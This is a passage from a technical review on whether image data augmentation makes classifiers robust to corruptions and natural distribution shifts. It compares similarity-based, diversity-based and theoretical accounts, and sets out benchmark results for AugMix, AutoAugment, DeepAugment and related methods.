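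Human judgement isn't a safe guide to similarity, since Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one kind of noise can fail to help with another that looks the same to people. Mintun and colleagues instead measure similarity inside a network trained with only standard augmentation. The network's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They describe a transformation t by how much it changes those numbers on average:

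$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if their lists are close together. To compare a whole policy with a corruption, they draw a set A of sample transformations from the policy $p_a$ and take the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest sample. They call this the minimal sample distance (MSD):

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\, \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

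Suppose each list has only two numbers, and a corruption's average is (10, 0). A policy produces three samples, (9, 1), (−6, 3) and (0, −7). The nearest is (9, 1), so the MSD is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. The average of the three samples is (1, −1), which is 9.1 away. Comparing averages would suggest that the policy is unlike this corruption, although one of its samples is almost the same. If a second corruption's average is (0, −8), the same policy has an MSD of 1 to it. A varied policy can therefore be close to many corruptions.

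### How many close samples a policy needs

Taking the minimum makes sense only if a network can learn from alterations that are rare in its training data. Mintun and colleagues checked this by training on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute this to neural networks' ability to memorise rare examples.

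They then trained a network on each of the 512 subsets of nine simple operations and ranked the subsets by MSD and by error. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and highest for impulse noise, at 0.90. Adding solarise to a subset brought it much closer to impulse noise, because both put bright pixels into the image. AugMix also uses solarise, so it overlaps with impulse noise even though it excludes noise operations.

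The correlation between MSD and error was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). For brightness, Mintun and colleagues suspect that the effect varies too much from image to image for an average to capture. MSD also did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

Part of the benefit may come from simple recalibration. In another test, Mintun and colleagues kept a trained network's weights fixed and used the augmented images to update only its batch-normalisation statistics, the stored averages it uses to rescale signals between layers. MSD still correlated well with the error, though less well than when the networks were trained on those images.

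Search algorithms mostly adjust how often a policy uses each operation, and another experiment gives an idea of how much that could help. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations and sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Training on only the closest 100 or so beat ordinary AugMix, but a larger set of the closest ones improved on it by only about one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones did about five points worse. Around 1,000 transformations chosen at random matched ordinary AugMix, which generates about five million.

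Choosing the transformations closest to the test corruptions requires knowing those corruptions in advance, yet it gained only a point over random sampling. The similarity account therefore predicts that the range of images a policy can produce matters more than exactly how often it uses each transformation. This fits the CIFAR results in the AugMix paper, where random operations beat the searched policy and blending them helped further. It doesn't explain why the searched policy beat random operations on ImageNet-C.

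The MSD account is also better at explaining why augmentation fails to help than why it hurts. A policy that produces nothing similar to fog shouldn't help with fog, but nothing in MSD implies that noise training should reduce accuracy on fog. Mintun and colleagues report that dissimilar operations usually do little harm if a similar one is also present. The frequency account still better explains the losses under noise training.

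### ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, good results on ImageNet-C might not carry over to other corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and obstructions. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten, each chosen so that a network trained with standard augmentation had an average error within one point of its error on ImageNet-C.

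For each candidate set, the researchers measured how far its corruptions were from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C, and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to that distance. The ten include plasma noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, and ripples like those of light through water. They made the selection using only a network with standard augmentation, and fixed the method before looking at results for other policies.

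The table gives the error of ResNet-50 on both benchmarks, with each method's gain over standard augmentation in percentage points. ANT trains the classifier on noise that a second network learns to make difficult for it.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | Gain | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | – | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 3.1 | 55.7% | 2.0 | 65% |
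| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 5.7 | 55.8% | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 8.8 | 56.6% | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 8.9 | 52.4% | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 9.3 | 53.9% | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 11.5 | 51.0% | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 17.1 | 48.3% | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of the image, did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only about an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness showed no consistent drop between the benchmarks, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment come from networks trained with other settings, so small differences between them and the other methods mean little.

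AutoAugment seems to transfer best, partly because its advantage over standard augmentation was smaller to begin with. Its error rose by only 0.7 points between the benchmarks, compared with 7.3 for Patch Gaussian. Losing the whole advantage would have raised AutoAugment's error by 2.7 points, from 55.0% to the 57.7% of standard augmentation, and Patch Gaussian's by 8.4.

AutoAugment's remaining gain also comes almost entirely from two of the ten corruptions. It lowered the error by 13.8 points on blue sample noise and 5.6 on the checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without those two corruptions, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix, compared with 57.4% for standard augmentation.

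Both exceptions may reflect similarities that the selection missed. AutoAugment shifts and rotates images, which leaves empty areas that resemble the hidden squares of the checkerboard. Blue sample noise resembles impulse noise from the original benchmark, and Mintun and colleagues concede that its large measured distance may be due to a flaw in their metric.

The gains transferred better on CIFAR-10, for which the researchers built a similar benchmark. AutoAugment's gain fell from 7.6 to 6.1 points, AugMix's from 15.9 to 11.1 and Patch Gaussian's from 10.0 to 3.3. Patch Gaussian also raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on chromatic aberration, which shifts the colours of an image apart as a poor lens does.

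Results on ImageNet-C-bar give no sign that searching for policies that improve clean accuracy produces more general robustness than designing them by hand. The hand-designed AugMix and DeepAugment had larger gains than AutoAugment on both benchmarks. AugMix's consistency loss may account for part of its lead. Its 11.1% error on CIFAR-10-C nearly equals the AugMix paper's result with that loss, which suggests that Mintun and colleagues used it too.

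Similarity does not explain the results for Stylized-ImageNet. Its repainted photographs look nothing like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet training on them improves performance on that benchmark, and two-thirds of the gain disappears on the new one. Mintun and colleagues suggest that style transfer, because it changes texture, may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions, and the new benchmark has fewer of those.

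One recommendation is to split corruptions into tuning and test sets, as researchers do with images, and to choose sets that don't resemble each other. The four tuning corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to its 15 test corruptions to serve this purpose.

### Affinity and diversity

Similarity to a corruption is of no use to a designer who doesn't know which corruptions to expect. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, describe an augmentation without reference to any test corruption. Affinity measures how far the altered images are from what an ordinary network can handle. To calculate it, one trains a network m on clean images and compares its accuracy on altered and unaltered validation images:

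$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \text{accuracy}(m, D_{\text{val}})$$

Rotation has an affinity of −20 points if a network classifies 90% of the original images correctly and 70% of the rotated ones. An affinity near zero means the augmentation barely changes the network's accuracy. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. More varied images are harder to fit, so the loss is higher.

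Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single operations. Neither measure predicted accuracy well alone. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity did better, and among those with similar affinity, more diversity generally helped. When they rotated images by 60° with probabilities from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily as rotation became more frequent, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability.

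An augmentation can distort images heavily and still help. Cutout with a 16-pixel square and rotation by 45° half the time both had affinities below −15 points, yet each raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. However, an augmentation helped only if it increased the number of distinct images in training, so altering each image once and keeping the result brought no benefit.

This suggests that some of the faster searches don't account for diversity. Fast AutoAugment's density matching essentially measures affinity, so an operation that does nothing would score close to the top. The method may still work because it pools many policies, which restores some diversity. Random policies that redraw the operation for every image should have high diversity without any search, which is consistent with the strong results of RandAugment and TrivialAugment.

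Affinity and diversity have limited use for explaining robustness, because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues related them only to clean accuracy. An augmentation's affinity and diversity are the same whatever the test set, so they can't explain why training with noise helps on shot noise but hurts on fog. They also don't reduce the compute needed to choose a policy, since measuring diversity takes a full training run, and that run would give the accuracy directly.

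### Flat minima

In the flat-minima theory of Yoo and Yoon, training on images close to the originals protects a network because a small change to an image is equivalent to a small change to the network's weights. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight of 3 outputs 6 when the input is 2. Raising the input by 0.2 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight by 0.3. If the loss stays low for inputs near 2, it must also stay low for weights near 3, which is the flat minimum the theory requires.

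For a real network, the theory's upper limit on the error under a shift has this form:

$$\text{error}_{\text{shifted}} < \text{loss}_{\text{augmented}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Div}(D, T) + \text{complexity}$$

The first term is the training loss on altered images, and Div measures how much the test distribution T differs from the original distribution D. The complexity term shrinks as the region of low loss grows. Fog and noise affect only Div, which doesn't depend on the augmentation, so a given policy should tighten the limit equally for every corruption. The theory therefore can't explain why performance improves on some corruptions and worsens on others.

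The theory doesn't easily explain the results with Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues drew the noise level for each training step from a range that starts at zero, which fills the space around each image in every direction, as the theory requires. Accuracy on the contrast corruption still fell by 25 points. Rotations, shifts and colour changes don't strictly meet the requirement, because they vary an image in only a few ways, while a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers that could each change.

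The flatness measurements are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, DeepAugment gave the flattest result by one of Yoo and Yoon's three measures, but a slightly sharper result than standard training by another. Despite its lack of close images, StyleAug had the highest accuracy on PACS, a test of shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

According to the theory, a policy's effectiveness depends on how closely its images surround the originals, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm chose the operations. RandAugment fits this theory, since its 19.7% error on CIFAR-10-C is between those of AugMix and standard training. PixMix, with 10.6% error, is still the exception to the theory.

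Yoo and Yoon also report CIFAR-10 results on the dissimilar corruptions, but these are hard to interpret. Yoo and Yoon list an error of 1.7% for AugMix, while Mintun and colleagues found 16.0% with the same architecture. The 1.7% is even lower than the 4.9% that the AugMix paper reports on clean images, so it probably isn't an ordinary test error on the dissimilar corruptions.

### An information-theoretic bound

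Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, ask how strong augmentation should be. They study the gap between a network's loss on new, unaltered images and its loss on the altered training images. With m training images and n altered copies of each, their upper limit on this gap has three parts:

$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(D\,\|\,D_{\text{aug}})} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}\,I(S;W)} + \tfrac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_S\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\,I^{Z_i}(E;W)}\right)$$

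R is a constant that reflects how widely the loss can vary. The first part measures how much the altered images, as a group, differ from the originals. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the second part, it measures how much the trained weights W reveal about the training images S, and a high value indicates memorisation. In the third, it measures how much the weights reveal about the particular alterations E, given the i-th training image.

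Stronger alterations make the first part larger. Bouyahia and colleagues calculate this for a simple problem, estimating the mean of a bell curve from samples with added noise. For one-dimensional data with a variance of 1, the first part is 0.07R when the noise variance is 0.1, 0.44R when it is 1 and 1.22R when it is 10. The second part shrinks as the noise grows, because each sample affects the result less. The third part grows with the noise but falls as the number of altered copies increases.

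Bouyahia and colleagues summarise the strength of a policy by its group diameter, the largest average distance that it moves any image:

$$\Delta = \sup_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[d(z, Gz)\big]$$

Here G is a random transformation and d is a distance between images. They conclude that a moderate diameter is best, because a small one does little to prevent memorisation and a large one distorts the data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues likewise found that an intermediate amount of rotation works best, and RandAugment's magnitude also needs tuning. The advice applies equally to searched and hand-designed policies, since the bound depends on the transformations and not on how they were chosen.

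However, the simple example doesn't support the conclusion. In the paper's plots for that example, the total limit rises with the strength of the noise, so it is tightest with no augmentation. The limit also applies to the gap and doesn't predict the error.

The bound covers new images from the original source, so it generally does not apply to corruptions. The only shifted test images it can cover are those altered by the training policy itself. The first part then vanishes, because training and test images come from the same distribution. This is the case of complete overlap. If the policy contains only noise, the bound does not cover fog.

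## Does augmentation help when the shift is natural rather than synthetic?

Augmentation sometimes helps on naturally shifted images, but much less reliably than on corrupted ones. The gains are largest when the new images differ in texture or sharpness, and small or absent when the content differs, as with shops photographed in another country. Most of the evidence concerns hand-designed pipelines, because few researchers have tested searched policies on natural shifts.

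### A second test set for CIFAR-10

One of the mildest natural shifts is between CIFAR-10's test set and a new set of images collected to imitate it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built the new set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* because researchers had been choosing models on the same test images for years, which might have inflated published accuracies. A broad range of networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on the new images.

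To build a new CIFAR-10 test set, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure closely. They drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied CIFAR-10, matched the mix of keywords within each class, and had two graduate students follow the original labelling instructions. A network trained to distinguish the new test set from the original was right at most 53% of the time, where chance gives 50%. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and did about equally well on each.

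Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data barely helped either, raising one network's accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. There is no visible change here for a designer to try to imitate, as there is with fog or noise.

AutoAugment still appears to help. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the two test sets from 4.6 to 2.9 points for the PyramidNet described earlier. But it also improved accuracy on the original test set, and more accurate networks tend to lose less on the new one, regardless of how they became accurate.

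### Separating robustness from accuracy

Recht and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on the new images is approximately

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \times \text{acc}_{\text{original}} - 72.7$$

with both accuracies in percent. A point of clean accuracy therefore brings about 1.7 points on the new images. Effective robustness is whatever accuracy remains after subtracting this prediction.

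PyramidNet without AutoAugment had a clean accuracy of 96.9%, so the formula predicts 1.69 × 96.9 − 72.7 = 91.1% on the new images. Its actual accuracy was 92.3%, so its effective robustness was 1.2 points. With AutoAugment, effective robustness was 1.9 points. AutoAugment raised accuracy on the new images by 3.2 points, and the formula predicts about 2.5 of those from the higher clean accuracy. The other 0.7 points correspond to about 13 of the 2,000 images.

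The table repeats the calculation for other networks, using the published accuracies.

| Network and augmentation | Original test set | New test set | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, standard | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% | +0.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, AutoAugment | 97.5% | 93.0% | 92.1% | +0.9 |
| Shake-Shake 64d, standard | 97.0% | 91.4% | 91.2% | +0.2 |
| Shake-Shake 64d, Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 91.4% | +1.6 |
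| PyramidNet, standard | 96.9% | 92.3% | 91.1% | +1.2 |
| PyramidNet, AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% | +1.9 |

Cutout added 1.4 points of effective robustness to Shake-Shake, about twice what AutoAugment added to either of the other networks. AutoAugment's usual CIFAR-10 recipe also includes a fixed Cutout step, so Cutout might account for much of AutoAugment's effect. These comparisons are rough because each accuracy on the new set is uncertain by about a point, and the networks with and without AutoAugment came from different code.

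The straight line also makes the most accurate networks look more robust than they are. It predicts that a perfect classifier would get only 96.3% of the new images right, so a highly accurate network will tend to beat the prediction even if it isn't unusually robust. To avoid this, Taori and colleagues fit their baseline after rescaling the accuracies, so that a given gain counts for more when accuracy is already high.

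### Weak transfer across ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, frames from two video collections, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. They fitted the baseline to 78 models trained without a particular focus on robustness, then checked whether other models did better than it predicted. Of these, 86 used a robustness intervention, such as special augmentation or adversarial training.

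Most interventions gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Among the models outside the baseline group, robustness to corruptions was weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24) and uncorrelated with it on ObjectNet (−0.01). The correlation was stronger on still frames from the two video collections, at 0.61 and 0.52.

Even a fairly high correlation is not a reliable guide to what to train on. Models that handled brightness changes well tended to have higher effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, with a correlation of 0.56 on one version of the brightness test. But when Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on brightness changes, its effective robustness rose only from −0.36 to −0.28 points.

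The next table shows some of their results for particular augmentations. The corruption column gives the average accuracy over all the corruptions they tested, a longer list than the usual 15.

| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.54 |
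| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.10 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Standard | 83.1% | 60.3% | +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | AutoAugment | 83.6% | 62.3% | +0.25 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | RandAugment | 83.5% | 63.4% | +0.08 |

Among the hand-designed pipelines, DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by only 0.7. DeepAugment alone raised effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by 1.5 points. Of the ResNet-50s, the one trained with CutMix had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest effective robustness.

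AutoAugment, the searched policy, had a small but consistent effect, raising effective robustness by 0.08 to 0.81 points across five sizes of EfficientNet (B1 to B5), with an average gain of 0.45. All five comparisons use the same 10,000 test images and closely related networks, so they are weaker evidence than five independent experiments.

RandAugment, which samples augmentations at random, did no better than AutoAugment on the newly collected photographs in ImageNet-V2. On EfficientNet-B7, the largest network with results for both methods, RandAugment had higher accuracy on synthetic corruptions (69.1% compared with 62.8%), but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was slightly lower (0.11 points compared with 0.32).

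The study's design may understate what AutoAugment and RandAugment achieve. Taori and colleagues counted networks trained with either method among the standard models that set the baseline, so any robustness these networks shared would have raised it. The effect is probably small, since few of the 78 baseline models used either method.

Some simple augmentations did help on one of the video collections, whose frames come from YouTube. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on these frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Both networks had positive effective robustness there, but the benefit didn't carry over consistently to other natural shifts. JPEG compression may have helped because YouTube compresses its videos, but Taori and colleagues leave the reason open.

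### Renditions, blur, shops and clothes

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an earlier version of the Taori paper, which they read as claiming that robustness interventions can't help with natural shifts. They tested that claim on four new datasets. Two, ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, are test sets for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The other two have their own training images and vary one known factor at a time.

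The gains were clearest on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 trained in different ways, with a larger network for comparison.

| Training | Ordinary images, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
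| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while leaving the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Style transfer cut the error on renditions by 5.4 points even though it lowered clean accuracy. The gain from AugMix alone is less notable, because ResNet-152 improved about as much with standard training.

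Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues found on Flickr by searching for class names plus the word "blurry". Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped here, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. This is useful evidence for synthetic tests, but it covers only blur, which ImageNet-C already simulates in several forms.

Augmentation helped far less with photographs of shops. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google StreetView images, all taken in 2019 in the United States, Mexico or Canada with a new type of camera. Changing the year or the camera had little effect on any of the classifiers. On images from France, however, the standard network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix reduced the French error to 55.4%, while style transfer and DeepAugment raised it to about 59%. French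 shops differ from North American ones in their architecture and window design, and none of these augmentations changes those features.

The clothing dataset varied the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of garments. On shifted images, AugMix raised mean average precision (higher is better) from 55.1 with standard training to 57.3. But it also raised the score on unshifted images by 2.8 points, so higher ordinary accuracy could explain the improvement on shifted images.

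This dataset also allowed a direct test of an augmentation designed for an expected shift. Random Erasure deletes rectangles from training images to imitate partly hidden objects. It raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. The augmentation designed for the shift may have helped less because a blank rectangle is a poor imitation of an arm or a bag in front of a shirt.

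Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a searched policy. The closest result on ImageNet-R comes from Taori and colleagues, who later added that test set to their comparison. Their most accurate network without extra training data was an EfficientNet trained with AutoAugment and AdvProp, which adds adversarial images. It reached 57.8% accuracy, and its effective robustness was 7.5 points, compared with 10.2 for ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. Because AutoAugment's contribution can't be separated from AdvProp's, it is unclear whether a searched policy helps with renditions.

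### How much do the two papers disagree?

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Taori and colleagues found substantial effective robustness when they tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R. They found none for DeepAugment on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no results on those test sets that contradict this. The groups disagree mostly about how far a result on one natural shift applies to others.

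The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across all interventions, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues excluded adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data, it rose to 0.76. ImageNet-C therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to ImageNet-R for ordinary augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with their own results on French shops.

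One way to reconcile the findings is Mintun and colleagues' account, in which augmentation helps when the altered images resemble the test images. On this account, style transfer and DeepAugment should help with renditions, because all three change texture, but should help little with French shops.

It also fits ImageNet-V2, where the difference seems to lie in which photographs the annotators accepted. Recht and colleagues made three versions of that test set from the same pool of correctly labelled images. They varied only how often annotators had to agree that an image showed its class:

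| Version of ImageNet-V2 | Average share of annotators who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing photographs that annotators selected more often turned a 12-point drop in accuracy into a small gain. Rotating images or changing their colours does not reproduce that kind of difference.

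The distance that Mintun and colleagues defined can't be used to test this explanation directly, because it compares an image with an altered copy of itself, and a painting of a goldfinch isn't an altered copy of any photograph in ImageNet. Without a version for unpaired images, similarity to a natural shift remains a matter of judgement. The clothing results give reason to distrust that judgement, since style transfer helped more with hidden clothes than did an operation that hides parts of the image.

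### Nineteen methods and no consistent winner

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Two come from WILDS: Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and iWildCam, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras in different places. The other four are simpler collections of shapes, toys and other objects.

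For each dataset, the researchers chose a label, such as tumour or healthy tissue, and a second attribute, such as the hospital, that should not affect the answer. They then created three kinds of shift:

- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes along with the label in training but not in the test, as when most tumour images come from one hospital.
- Low-data drift: some values of the attribute are rare in training.
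- Unseen data: some values are missing from training altogether.

They tuned every method's settings and repeated each run with five random seeds, so the comparison is fairer than one between networks published by other groups. No method was always best. On average across datasets, translating images between attribute values with a generative network worked best under spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet worked best under low-data drift. On unseen data, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation ranked near the top most consistently.

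Those averages are relatively weak evidence about natural shift, because four of the six datasets are the simpler ones. Pretraining did best on those four when the test contained unseen attribute values. For unseen hospitals, the best method was either augmentation or DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features don't reveal which hospital an image came from. For unseen camera locations, changing the network architecture helped more than any of the augmentations.

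The comparison included one searched policy, AutoAugment, alongside RandAugment and AugMix without its consistency loss. All three gave more variable results than the standard ImageNet augmentation, which people had designed years earlier for clean accuracy. Wiles and colleagues do not conclude that AutoAugment is generally better or worse than the other two. They found that all the fixed augmentations performed poorly on a smaller training set, whereas pretraining and translation between attribute values still helped.

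### Altering the feature that varies

The results vary because a policy that draws from a long list of operations will include harmful ones on some datasets, even if it works well on average. Wiles and colleagues tested each of RandAugment's operations separately on unseen data, and none helped on every dataset. Inverting colours improved accuracy on two collections of simple shapes but lowered it on the wildlife photographs. Colour changes improved accuracy on most datasets but lowered it on the tissue images.

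Their model of a distribution shift makes clearer what an operation should do. Suppose an image x has a label and other attributes, written together as y¹ to yᴷ. The probability of finding a particular image with those attributes is

$$p(x, y^{1:K}) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

The first factor is the frequency of each combination, such as tumour tissue from hospital A. The second is what images with that combination look like. In this model, a shift changes only the first factor. Augmentation can compensate by producing realistic images of the combinations that are rare in training.

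Suppose a training set has 500 images from each of two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 450 tumour images and 50 healthy ones, and hospital B supplies the reverse. A classifier could label 90% of the images correctly just by recognising the colour of each hospital's stain. Adding a copy of every image in the other hospital's colours gives each stain 500 tumour images and 500 healthy ones. The stain then no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use features of the tissue.

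A general colour operation could break the same shortcut, but it might also produce colours that no hospital uses or blur a difference that matters for the diagnosis. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a classifier wastes capacity when it learns to ignore changes that never occur. Domain knowledge can therefore help more than additional variety, because the designer can use it to decide which differences to remove and which to keep.

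Wiles and colleagues made such copies with CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to translate between two groups of images without matched pairs. They call this "learned" augmentation and classify AutoAugment as "heuristic", so their favourable results for learned augmentation don't apply to searched policies. CycleGAN was the most consistent method under spurious correlation, the situation in the hospital example.

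It gained less on unseen data, such as images from a new hospital. A translator can only generate images in the style of hospitals it was trained on, although a classifier that learns to ignore the differences between those hospitals may still do better on a new one. The approach also requires a label for the relevant attribute on each training image, and its benefit depends on the quality of the translation. Wiles and colleagues recommend starting with hand-written operations that match a known source of variation, and training a generative network only if those don't help. They describe how to choose the operations without trying every combination as an unsolved problem.

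### Augmentation compared with more training data

Pretraining can bring in kinds of images that no operation would create. Taori and colleagues tested one large architecture, ResNeXt-101 32x8d, with three kinds of training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet training | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.34 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.25 |
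| Pretraining on 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.59 |

Augmentation helped more than pretraining on corrupted images but less on newly collected photographs. Even with roughly a thousand times as much data, pretraining produced only a small gain on ImageNet-V2, and more data doesn't always produce a gain. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23.

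On ImageNet-R, the best model trained with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, compared with 11.2 for ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix. But models pretrained on Instagram images may already have seen many renditions, because Instagram contains drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude. In the ResNet-50 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as standard ImageNet, cut the error on renditions by only 1.1 points, while AugMix cut it by 5.0 without any new images.

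These experiments mostly treat augmentation and pretraining as alternatives, but a developer can use both by fine-tuning a pretrained network on augmented images. The two gains might add up, or pretraining might already provide the invariance that a network would learn from augmentation. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining all their models could change how the methods rank. Settling the question would require fine-tuning the same pretrained network with and without each policy and comparing the results on several natural shifts. The pretrained networks in these three papers date from 2021 or earlier, so the size of their gains may not carry over to newer models.

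## How do policies that adapt during training work, and are they more robust?

A fixed policy draws from the same range of alterations throughout training, even after the classifier has learned to handle most of them. With an adaptive policy, the training program repeatedly measures how the current classifier responds to altered or unaltered images, adjusts the alterations accordingly, and trains the classifier on the newly altered images.

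Adaptive policies can reduce errors on corrupted images, but the best results come from combining them with hand-designed pipelines such as AugMix and DeepAugment. Researchers have tested several adaptive policies only on clean images or against adversarial attacks, neither of which measures robustness to distribution shift.

### Training on the alterations with the highest loss

Several adaptive methods share an objective that Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, write as

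$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\tau \in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_w(\tau(x)),\,y)\big]$$

Here w is the classifier's weights, τ is an alteration, and S is the set of allowed alterations. The inner step picks the alteration that gives the current classifier the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts w to lower that loss. Random augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over S.

Suppose S contains three altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "goldfinch".

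| Alteration | Probability of "goldfinch" | Loss before training on solarised images | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Lower contrast | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Solarising | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 |

The policy selects solarising because solarised images have the highest loss. The classifier then trains on them until their loss falls to 0.60. Lower contrast now has the highest loss, so the policy selects it for the next round.

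The set S needs a limit, because the easiest way to raise the loss is to destroy the image. With an entirely black image, a ten-class classifier could do no better than give each class a probability of 0.1. The loss would be 2.30, higher than for any alteration in the table, and training on black images would teach the classifier nothing about goldfinches. A milder alteration can also make the label false. Yang and colleagues give the example of house numbers, where a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9. Nothing in the training loop checks whether a person would still agree with the label, so each method uses a substitute, such as a cap on magnitude.

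### Adversarial AutoAugment

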